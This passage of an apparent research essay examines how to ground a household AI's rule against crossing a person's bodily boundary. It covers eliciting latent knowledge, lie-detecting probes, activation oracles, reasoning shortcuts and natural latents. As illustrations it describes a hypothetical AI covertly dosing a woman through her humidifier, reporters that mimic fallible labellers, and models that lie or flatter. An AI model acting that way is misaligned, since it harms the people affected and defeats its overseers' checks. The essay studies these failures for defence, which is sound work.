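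Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a reporter, a component that answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage to work out what a person watching it would conclude.

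The same split can occur with a person's boundary. Suppose the household AI considers adding an odourless compound to the woman's humidifier. The compound would pass from her lungs into her blood and make her more willing to agree to whatever anyone suggests. The camera would show the humidifier and her good mood, but not the compound entering her body.

| What the AI does | What the labeller sees | Direct translator | Human simulator |
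|---|---|---|---|
| tells her a joke | the whole event | no violation | no violation |
| injects her with a sedative | the needle | violation | violation |
| adds the compound to the humidifier | a cheerful woman | violation | no violation |

Labelled scenes like the first two can't distinguish the two reporters, because both get every one right. The reporters differ only on the third, which nobody could have labelled correctly from the footage. There is still a leak. If the AI releases the compound on a random half of all days, and she agrees to a proposal 90% of the time with it and 50% without, the compound carries about 0.15 bits of information about each of her decisions. The labeller's model of the house doesn't include the compound, so a reporter that copies the labeller's reasoning misses the leak.

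Mistakes in the labels would make matters worse. If labellers miss covert influence in some training scenes, the simulator reproduces their incorrect labels and the translator does not, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They suggest penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative, and training another AI to point out ways a labeller might be wrong.

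They also try to break the tie with better data. A member of the team could secretly put the compound in the humidifier and then label the scene correctly. That would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick people know. AI assistants could teach people new tricks, but training a network may discover things more efficiently than any process that also explains them. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no counterpart to "woman" or "sense organ", and then they could label only the footage. This is the ontology identification problem, which the better labels were meant to solve.

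The other approach is to look at how a reporter works as well as what it answers. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the translator, and find a counterexample to each.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| being complicated | a translator needs a dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows |
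| computing for a long time | a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | simulating people may be quick on the training scenes, and searching a huge predictor slow |
| reading the predictor's last steps | only the simulator needs the finished footage | it can stop as soon as it is clear what people will believe |
| working with many different predictors | a simulator works with any predictor that produces footage | it can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
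| inconsistent answers across scenes | a simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it | it can adjust its answers to pass the checks that people know how to run |

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* counts a proposal as defeated if it fails for even one plausible kind of predictor. Real training might still produce the translator, and the report suggests that translating may be the most natural way to answer. The penalties on computing time and inconsistency were the hardest proposals to defeat. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

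Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved versions of the central claims. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, unless something in the method favours one optimal agent over another. The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because it rules out certainty only for methods that respond only to behaviour, and leaves open methods that use the network's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers already share one set of variables, which makes the problem easier than it is for a boundary.

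### Influences that no question covers

Even a perfect translator might not report everything that a boundary rule forbids. Christiano and colleagues aim only for answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Suppose somebody asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but a tiny machine in his brain worked out the answer and moved his neurons. A reporter that attributes his answer to his schooling is plainly wrong. But if tiny machines make him say "seven" when somebody asks for a random number from one to ten, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better account of such choices even when no machines are present.

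The definition of infiltration has no such exception. If the machines are part of the environment and are equally likely to force any of the ten numbers, they contribute about 3.3 bits. The compound in the humidifier is more like this case than the Paris one, since nobody expects to know why a person is in a slightly better mood today. A boundary definition therefore requires information that this narrow kind of reporter isn't guaranteed to provide.

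Christiano and colleagues propose to deal with hidden influence by comparing possible futures. Suppose a ten-second advertisement is chosen so cleverly that a man who watches it decides five years later to devote his life to making paperclips. He can look back through his own history and find nothing wrong. But beforehand he would have been equally happy to watch any of many other advertisements, and in nearly all of those futures he thinks making paperclips is a poor use of his life. The manipulation can be detected from the difference between this future and nearly all the others.

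This comparison resembles measuring infiltration, since both vary the surroundings and look for an effect on the person. But the advertisement reaches him through his eyes, so only the comparison would count it. The comparison also requires a world model that can be used to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano and colleagues say that this may remain an open problem even if someone solves the narrow one.

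### Reading hidden knowledge out of language models

Experiments on language models show that the ambiguity between the two reporters occurs in practice and that suitable labels can sometimes resolve it. Most of these experiments use linear probes, which learn a weighted sum of a model's activations that separates true cases from false ones.

An early experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually recovered the model's latent knowledge regardless of its answer, especially from the middle layers.

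Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the ambiguity in a simple game. A model receives a secret bit and learns through rewards to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations might track either. Jayabahu tests such probes on conversations with rivals, using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is exactly reversed.

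On a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals, probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on average, because they were tracking the expected answer or something close to it. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the true bit. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the bit outright, they may only have read a stored copy of it.

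The ally labels don't always produce the wrong probe. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu also compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, so accuracy on the easy cases with allies was no guide to which probe to trust.

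Researchers could break the tie here because they knew the secret bit in every conversation. The equivalent for the woman would be staged scenes of covert influence, which can cover only the methods that somebody thought of.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well probes carry over between kinds of truth. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four. But they did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. This is worrying because a sycophantic answer is close to what a human simulator would give. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had missed.

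But finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the specialised directions strengthened it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which determines how well a probe separates the intended concept from accidental ones.

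An activation oracle comes closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. It is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests whether oracles can recover secret words and facts about invented people from models trained on that information. The trained models themselves correctly answered only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about those people, but more than 80% of open questions. In some model families, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the trained models did.

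*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle further on the activations it is supposed to read can leave it unable to detect the concept it should report. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check. Reading activations also isn't always the best way to uncover what a model knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. Tools that read the models' internal state helped uncover the knowledge, but starting a model's reply for it and letting it continue worked better.

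A different remedy is to tell the model how good each label is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used a reward that often favoured agreement to train a model to judge a user's answers to addition problems. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the test prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions and 47.4% before any training. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement.

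For the household AI, each label could come with a note of how much the labeller could see. The designers could then have the network predict the label that someone who sees everything would give. But the training data would contain no labels from such a person, so the prediction would still depend on how the network extrapolates from the labels it has.

### Would success prove too much?

A broader argument is that a fully reliable reporter would be too powerful to be credible. Suppose a method takes labels for a limited set of easy cases and returns a reporter with two guarantees: it never approves a plan that is a violation, and it correctly approves at least one plan outside the easy set.

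The procedure then adds the newly approved plans to the easy set, trains another world model and reporter on the larger set, and repeats. If no reporter ever wrongly approves a plan, the labels stay correct. If it is also always possible to find a world model whose internal calculations support one more step, the process can't settle until it has approved every harmless plan, so a guarantee about one small step beyond the easy cases extends to all cases.

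The right answer in an unfamiliar case depends on what people value, even when the question sounds purely factual. If a machine replaced an object with its mirror image, atom by atom, a mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. A mirrored dog would look healthy but then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Turning either one around would do no harm. To determine that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, a reporter needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, which the labels for easy cases don't provide. Refusing to judge strange cases doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the reporter would still have to identify which changes are strange in a way that matters. This argument implies that no method can offer both guarantees from a finite set of easy labels, though nobody has turned it into a proof.

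Critics object that repeatedly training a reporter on its own verdicts adds no new evidence, so it can't decide between two possibilities that the original labels leave open. Defenders reply that repetition might slowly calculate what the labels already imply. This largely concedes the objection, because the result still depends on how much the labels imply. The conclusion then rests on the assumption that another useful world model can always be found, and most of what looks absurd in the conclusion is already in that assumption.

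Reporters can also improve forever without covering every case. For example, if each new reporter can ignore one more empty chair in the room than the previous one, the set of approved plans grows forever without including any that involve humidifiers.

A perfect guarantee is unrealistic. If each round has an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance that 100 rounds add none is only about 37%. Checking each verdict with several reporters would help less than it seems, because reporters trained on the same labels may share errors.

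Finally, a reporter could answer "unclear" in doubtful cases, and the AI could restrict itself to plans whose effects are clear. Such a reporter couldn't settle whether a mirrored dog is healthy, but the AI wouldn't need the answer. This is the most practical of the replies, and it weakens the argument considerably. The remaining difficulty is that a doubtful case may not look doubtful. Someone who has never heard of mirrored molecules would take a mirrored dog for an ordinary healthy one.

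### A hand-written rule over learned concepts

A hand-written definition could make the labellers' task much easier. They would only have to say which things belong to the woman, because the formula would replace their judgements about influences. Infiltration would count the compound in the humidifier even if no labeller had heard of it, provided the world model represents the compound and the map correctly assigns it to E and her brain to V.

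In such a combination, which researchers call neurosymbolic, a network turns raw input into concepts and written rules derive an answer from them. Researchers often train the network only on the final answers, so it can learn concepts with the wrong meanings that still produce accurate answers that obey the rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut. For example, if a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a network that confuses the two still stops the car whenever it should. This can happen even when the rules are complete and correct and the data are error-free and cover every combination of lights and pedestrians.

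The exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, gives the simplest case for a boundary. An influence crosses the woman's boundary if exactly one of its two ends is inside her. Suppose people label influences as crossing or not crossing, and the network has to learn what "inside" means. It could learn the exact opposite:

| Source | Target | Crossing? | Source as the network reads it | Target as the network reads it | Rule's answer |
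|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside | outside | no | inside | inside | no |
| outside | inside | yes | inside | outside | yes |
| inside | outside | yes | outside | inside | yes |
| inside | inside | no | outside | outside | no |

Every answer is correct even though all the concepts are wrong. If the AI then followed a second rule against altering anything inside her, it would protect the furniture but could still alter her organs.

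Critch's formulas have the same symmetry. Swapping V with E and A with P turns the formula for infiltration into the formula for exfiltration, and vice versa. A rule that puts the same limit on both leaks therefore doesn't distinguish the woman from the rest of the world. The formula for infiltration also always treats V and A as a pair, so its value stays the same if a map labels some of her muscles as organs and some of her organs as muscles.

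Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, formally link reasoning shortcuts to the best solutions of the training objective. A network that has learned a shortcut may therefore be unable to improve on that objective with further training. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) states that shortcuts occur whenever the rules allow the correct answer to follow from the wrong concepts. Replacing strict rules with approximate ones usually preserves the shortcuts.

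The damage appears when someone uses the concepts for another task. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) finds that concepts learned through a shortcut on an addition task fail on sums with new digits and on multiplication with the old ones. For example, if a 0 appears only beside a 2 in training, a network can read both as 1 and get every sum right, but it will give their product as 1 instead of 0. A boundary map could fail in the same way, because its purpose is to apply the concepts to plans that nobody has labelled.

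The number of shortcuts depends on what the network is allowed to do. If it can process both ends of an influence together, it can replace each of the four situations in the table with either of the two that have the same answer. This allows 16 consistent readings, one of which is correct. If it must classify each end separately by the same rule, only the correct reading and its opposite remain.

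Further labels can rule out the opposite reading. A second task could mark the influences that lie wholly inside her, since swapping inside and outside changes those answers. The labels could also give the direction of each crossing. Labelling a few places directly takes the least work. If the labelled influences link all the places in the house into one network, they determine which places are on the same side, and the single label "her stomach is inside" then determines which side is inside. If the influences form several unconnected groups, each group needs its own label.

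This result is encouraging for hand-written definitions, because people can say where a stomach is much more reliably than they can recognise covert influence. But the result assumes that every place is either inside or outside and stays that way, and that the labelled influences are typical. If every violation in the training data came from a burglar, "inside the house" would fit the labels just as well as "inside the woman".

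A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this trivial shortcut from one in which the network learns a different meaning. A map that gives V and A the same values at all times has zero infiltration in every situation, so a training objective that rewarded low infiltration would favour it. Labelling the concepts themselves would also exclude that map.

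Labelled examples would still leave open how to extend the concepts to things nobody labelled. Suppose people have labelled the woman's heart, lungs and brain as interior, and the air and furniture as environment. The maps "everything under her skin" and "everything her body grew" both fit these labels, but they disagree about a pacemaker and about a tiny self-contained device that the AI might implant. Under the first map, infiltration would register the device only while it was entering her body. Afterwards the device would be part of V, and the formula would attribute the device's effects on her to her own interior.

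## Deriving the map from structure that two models share

Labels for a heart and a sofa don't determine how the AI will classify an implant. It would be better to have a proof that some function of the AI's learned variables, whatever they are, returns the concept people had in mind. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives such a proof for concepts that meet certain conditions. Its theorem is the strongest reason so far to think that mathematics could guarantee a translation between two ontologies, which training on labels can't do.

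### What a mediator has to contain

In this example, people and the AI each have a model of the same house. Both models divide the observations into the same two sets, X₁ and X₂, such as camera and microphone recordings, and give them the same probabilities. The models can otherwise differ completely, and their latent variables may have nothing obvious in common.

A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two series of rolls. A variable is redundant if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which any small patch of a photograph of it reveals. A natural latent meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, since any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it and distant portions are otherwise unrelated.

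The central theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. To see why, suppose you know the value of a mediator Λ but are still unsure about a redundant variable Λ′. Seeing X₁ would settle Λ′. Since X₂ also determines Λ′, you could then narrow X₂ down to the values that go with that Λ′. But Λ mediates, so once you know Λ, you can't learn anything more about X₂ from X₁. You therefore can't have been unsure about Λ′.

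The argument survives small errors, which simply add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁ ; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Here H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains after learning Λ. The mutual information measures how far Λ falls short of mediating, and the two entropies after it measure how far Λ′ falls short of being redundant.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. Beforehand she considers every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, mostly from coins that are close to fair. Their bound doubles that error, so the bias determines the median to within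 about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately improves the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Suppose people want their latent to be a function of the AI's latent whatever mediator the AI uses. The AI could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Memorising camera footage is a poor way to model a house, but it meets the mediation condition. The people's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. It must also mediate, because otherwise a constant would qualify. If both models use natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other.

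However, natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that quantity. Most pairs of observations don't meet these conditions, and nearly all the useful cases are approximate.

### Does a boundary qualify?

*Natural Latents* doesn't discuss boundaries, so what follows is an inference from the theorem and not a published result.

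Let X₁ be the inside of a person and X₂ the outside. A Markov blanket mediates between them by definition, but it is redundant only if its state can be determined from the inside alone and from the outside alone, and usually it can't. In the example of the lamp and the imperfect eye, the eye's state can be determined exactly from the brain, but the lamp leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. An AI could use the lamp's state as its mediator between lamp and brain. That latent would satisfy every condition of the theorem, but no function of it would recover the eye's state. Real skin is even further from redundant, because most of what its receptors register leaves no trace in the person's surroundings and very little in memory.

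A perfect eye would pass, but then the lamp, the eye and the brain all carry the same bit, so the translated latent belongs equally to all three. The theorem guarantees that the AI's model contains certain information, but a boundary definition also depends on where that information is. Infiltration, for example, depends on whether the bit belongs to E, P or V.

Taking "inside" and "outside" as the two parts is also circular. The theorem starts from observations that both models already divide in the same way, so this choice assumes the division that the grounding map was meant to supply. X₁ and X₂ have to be things that people and the AI can both identify beforehand, such as two recordings.

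When the parts are recordings, a person's identity meets the conditions for translation much better than her boundary does. The camera records the woman's face and the microphone records her voice, and either recording is enough to tell her from her brother. Her identity doesn't mediate between the two recordings, since a cold changes both her face and her voice. But for the translation that grounding needs, it's enough that the people's concept is redundant and the AI's latents mediate.

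Many world models would satisfy the mediation condition by construction. If the household AI's compressed state Z is the only route by which past recordings affect its predictions, then within its model Z mediates between past and future recordings. If the AI's predictions are also good, and both past and future footage show who lives in the house, then Z must contain that fact even if training used no labels, in whatever ontology training produced.

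Location works too if the sensors are good enough. Say the woman is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, so there are two bits of uncertainty. If the camera system and the microphone each identify the right room 99% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other rooms, any latent that mediates between them leaves at most about 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the room. If they are right only 90% of the time, the bound rises to 1.25 bits, which guarantees little. Location also changes, so past and future footage can both reveal it only over short intervals, while identity lasts for years. *Natural Latents* generalizes this point to systems in which part of the state stays constant while the rest keeps getting scrambled. The constant part is approximately a natural latent between an early state and a late one.

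A latent that identifies an individual doesn't always give the boundary of that individual's body. A reply in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), an earlier and more informal version of the argument, gives the example of one cat's genome, which is a latent spread over all the cells of that cat. The woman's genome can likewise be read from nearly any of her cells, but defining her body as whatever carries it would include a drop of her blood on a kitchen knife and exclude a kidney transplanted into her.

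Even for identity, the theorem shows that a function exists but doesn't provide it or limit its complexity. Wentworth and Lorell grant that two agents who want to communicate would still have the hard work of finding which words refer to which latents. Redundancy also covers only what several observations reveal, which is a more serious limit for a safety rule. The compound in the humidifier appears in neither the footage nor the sound, so there is no guarantee that the AI's latents contain it in a form people could read. A human simulator and a direct translator give different answers about hidden influences like this one.

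### Almost the same predictions

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but is much less tolerant of differences in what the two models predict, as Wentworth and Lorell had themselves shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Their counterexample is a communication channel, say a cable, that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. If the cable works, the output equals the input. If it's broken, the output is random and unrelated to the input. The AI is almost certain that the cable works and people are almost certain that it's broken, and each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

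The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is then about 50 bits in either direction, because moving from one opinion to the other takes about 50 bits of evidence. That is tiny compared with the two million bits being predicted, yet the natural latents have nothing in common. The AI's latent is the entire million-bit message, which can be read at either end of the cable, while people's latent is empty because the two ends are already independent in their model. Each latent satisfies its conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

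One might object that these predictions aren't nearly the same in any ordinary sense, since the two sides expect completely different things from the next transmission. Wentworth and Lorell considered replacing KL divergence with another measure of closeness but were reluctant to give up its connections to information theory and thermodynamics. Some readers thought the fragility was reasonable, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can and should change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate ontology for each hypothesis about the cable instead of deriving one from the mixture.

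One partial repair builds the latent by resampling, drawing a fresh value for each observation given all the others. In the cable example, the two sides' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what the latents imply about the two ends of the cable differs by only about 100 bits in expectation. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound for latents of this kind, which they called mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. Another partial repair gives both agents a universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with short programs. Any difference between the agents' priors, measured in bits, then adds to the error.

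*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives the simpler reply that the two agents could settle such differences by experiment, because they make different predictions. One transmission is enough to test the cable, because if a million random bits arrive intact, that evidence far outweighs prior odds of a quadrillion to one against a working cable.

This works well for cables but less well for a boundary rule. With a boundary rule, some of the most important disagreements are about what would happen if somebody did the forbidden thing, such as releasing an unfamiliar compound in the woman's bedroom, and the AI can't be allowed to find out by trying. Laboratory evidence could replace some of these experiments, but only for influences that somebody has thought to study.

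### A proof withdrawn and replaced

*Natural Latents* uses a strict, "deterministic" redundancy, in which each set of observations fixes the latent's value. The older "stochastic" redundancy requires only that once you have seen one set, the other adds nothing about the latent, even if its value is still uncertain. If you attach a random number unrelated to the observations to a natural latent, the result is still stochastically redundant but no longer deterministically redundant.

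Stochastic natural latents are easier to test for in data, while deterministic ones give the clean guarantee of translation. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether finding a stochastic one means that a deterministic one also exists. This is easy to prove when no errors are allowed, but the approximate case turned out to be very hard.

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in which the errors grew at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in it, which Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair. The theorems of *Natural Latents* were unaffected, because they assume deterministic redundancy, but it was again unclear how widely they applied.

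Lorell produced a new proof in August 2026 after working with large language models for about a month. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for two observations with finitely many possible values, there is always a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant times the total error of any stochastic latent. The constant in the first version was 1,771. Others have since lowered it to 96, also with AI help, and proved a version for any number of observations. Numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2.

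The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a constant of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1.8 bits, a bound too loose to be useful for a yes-or-no concept. A constant of 96 lowers the bound to about 0.1 bits.

The new theorem doesn't help with the imperfect eye. The eye isn't a natural latent even in the stochastic sense, because someone who has seen the lamp can still learn more about the eye from the brain.

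### Condensation

A natural latent captures what a set of observations has in common as a single unit, but information about a person comes in layers. The woman's identity shows in nearly everything she does, her mood shows in her face and voice, and the state of one fingertip shows almost nowhere. Sam Eisenstat, who also devised the argument about agents that move, has a theory of such layers called condensation.

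In *Condensation* (2025), Demski explains the idea with the example of an information desk. The clerks answer a fixed list of questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Ordinary data compression would pack everything into one illegible notebook, but minimizing the text fetched favors keeping separate things apart and writing shared things down once.

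Suppose the questions are "What does the camera show?" and "What does the microphone record?" Both answers reveal whether the woman is at home. The camera also shows whether the lamp is on, and the microphone also records whether the radio is on. If each of these three facts is an independent bit, the costs in bits are:

| Notebooks | Camera only | Microphone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| one with everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
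| one for each question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| one shared, two private | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement requires exactly as much information as the answers contain, whatever the visitor asks. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. The notebooks are the latent variables, and the shared one contains only the fact that the woman is at home.

Two people who each condense the same questions perfectly will end up with matching latents. More precisely, each person's version of a latent, taken together with all the more general ones above it, determines the other's. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that agreement between natural latents is a special case. Any approximate natural latent gives a simple condensation with twice the error. A good condensation, in turn, contains a weaker kind of natural latent for every subset of the questions,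 which can be recovered even if any one of the answers is missing. Condensation therefore provides many translatable pieces, while the theory of natural latents provides one. It also keeps the private remainders, such as the state of the lamp, which natural latents leave out.

The tags could help define boundaries because they record which observations each latent bears on. A latent that affects the woman's pulse, skin temperature and voice but not the picture from the street could be part of her. This too is only a suggestion from the theory. Somebody would still have to choose the questions, and Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes both theories as starting from agreement on a few given variables, such as scientific instrument readings, and deriving agreement on abstract concepts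 from it.

Perfect condensation also requires strong redundancy, because each answer alone must be enough to recover every latent that contributes to it. Some data has no condensation that comes close to perfect. Demski adds that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is somewhat artificial.

Eisenstat's survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), relaxes the requirements. In "almost perfect" condensation, a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough group of the observations it affects. If the latents are also well separated in scale, the latents of two such condensations still match one to one. Without that separation, each latent in one is determined by a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat illustrates the second case with a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at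 each step. Two models can summarise the same path by recording its height at different points, and to find a height in one model you need a few neighbouring heights from the other.

The parts of a body are often not well separated in scale. In Eisenstat's example, a tree and its branches make the matching harder because a large branch is too big to ignore when estimating the tree's shape. A woman and her arm would pose the same problem. One latent in the people's model, such as the state of her hand, might correspond to three in the AI's model, one of which also describes the cup she is holding. A grounding map could combine all three, but nobody could sort the AI's latents one by one into V, A, P and E. Eisenstat also sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a visual scene admit this kind of condensation at all, and visual scenes are much of what a household AI would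 observe.

### Do trained networks share their variables?

The theorems describe what would follow if two models met certain conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different networks learn similar concepts, including the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

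The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision model picks the ten other pictures it represents most similarly, and a language model does the same with the captions. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, counting a picture and its caption as one item. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for a typical pair of models, so the lists shared between one and two items out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01.

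When Koepke and colleagues then enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision models or two language models didn't fall in this way. Agreement between text and images also held steady when the lists grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine structure.

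These results suggest that many networks would draw the broad distinctions a boundary relies on, such as the one between a woman and a chair. There is only weak evidence that they agree on finer distinctions, such as those between her skin and her sleeve or between sleep and sedation.

Measured similarity also depends on the method used. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that deeper or wider networks get higher similarity scores regardless of what they have learned. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled pairs, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand items, even the ten nearest neighbours mostly reflect broad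 categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of vision and language models with a similar correction and found that relational structure converges rather than exact geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that there is no single answer, because different criteria of alignment detect different shared structure.

Some similarity between models doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics.

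The newest results are more favourable to convergence. Koepke and colleagues had found that better language models no longer aligned better with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that alignment does keep improving with newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But alignment between text and images was still far below alignment within either modality.

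*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a network's internal state that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lines up the directions in a language model with those in a vision model. The paper also takes a word's direction from a text-only model, rotates it, and adds it to the internal state for one region of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model then identified a different object in that region and nowhere else. This is much better evidence for grounding than a similarity score, because the rotated direction changed the second model's output.

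*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, by Ziyin and Chuang, proves convergence in a simplified setting: deep linear networks, in which each layer only takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Two such networks can have different sizes and different training data and still learn the same representation up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property. Training finds ones that do because of the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights in small random steps. The paper also lists six ways to break the result, such as training on unrelated data or removing the noise.

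Agreement up to a rotation isn't enough for a boundary test, because rotating the lamp and the eye by 45 degrees turned zero infiltration into 0.18 bits. Somebody has to fit the rotation using items whose meaning is already known in both models, as the experiment with words did. Once people have a good grounding map for one network, they might then be able to carry it over to another with far fewer labels.

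In 2026, critics also objected that convergence may come from shared human data rather than from the structure of the world. People photograph what interests them, framed in ways they like, and write about the same things using categories they already have. Two networks trained on this material will both learn about cars and dogs because that is what the material is about. A network trained only on protein folding or the distribution of galaxies might develop concepts with no counterpart in either of the first two. Defenders of convergence can answer that a capable enough network trained on all of this data together would still arrive at one model. The critics reply that even this data would contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments they designed.

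The objection is persuasive against the claim that every intelligence must find the same concepts. It matters less for a household AI, because "woman", "hand" and "asleep" are human concepts, and it is useful if networks learn them from human data, whatever the reason. But this benefit depends on how developers train the system. If a later version learned mostly from its own sensors or from simulations, the experiments on today's networks would be a poor guide to its concepts. If the new version predicted the same recordings equally well, the guarantee for redundant variables would still hold, but people might have to find the function again.

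## Building the ontology by hand

If people wrote the world model themselves, they wouldn't have to find such a function for each new version of a network, because they would decide what each variable means.

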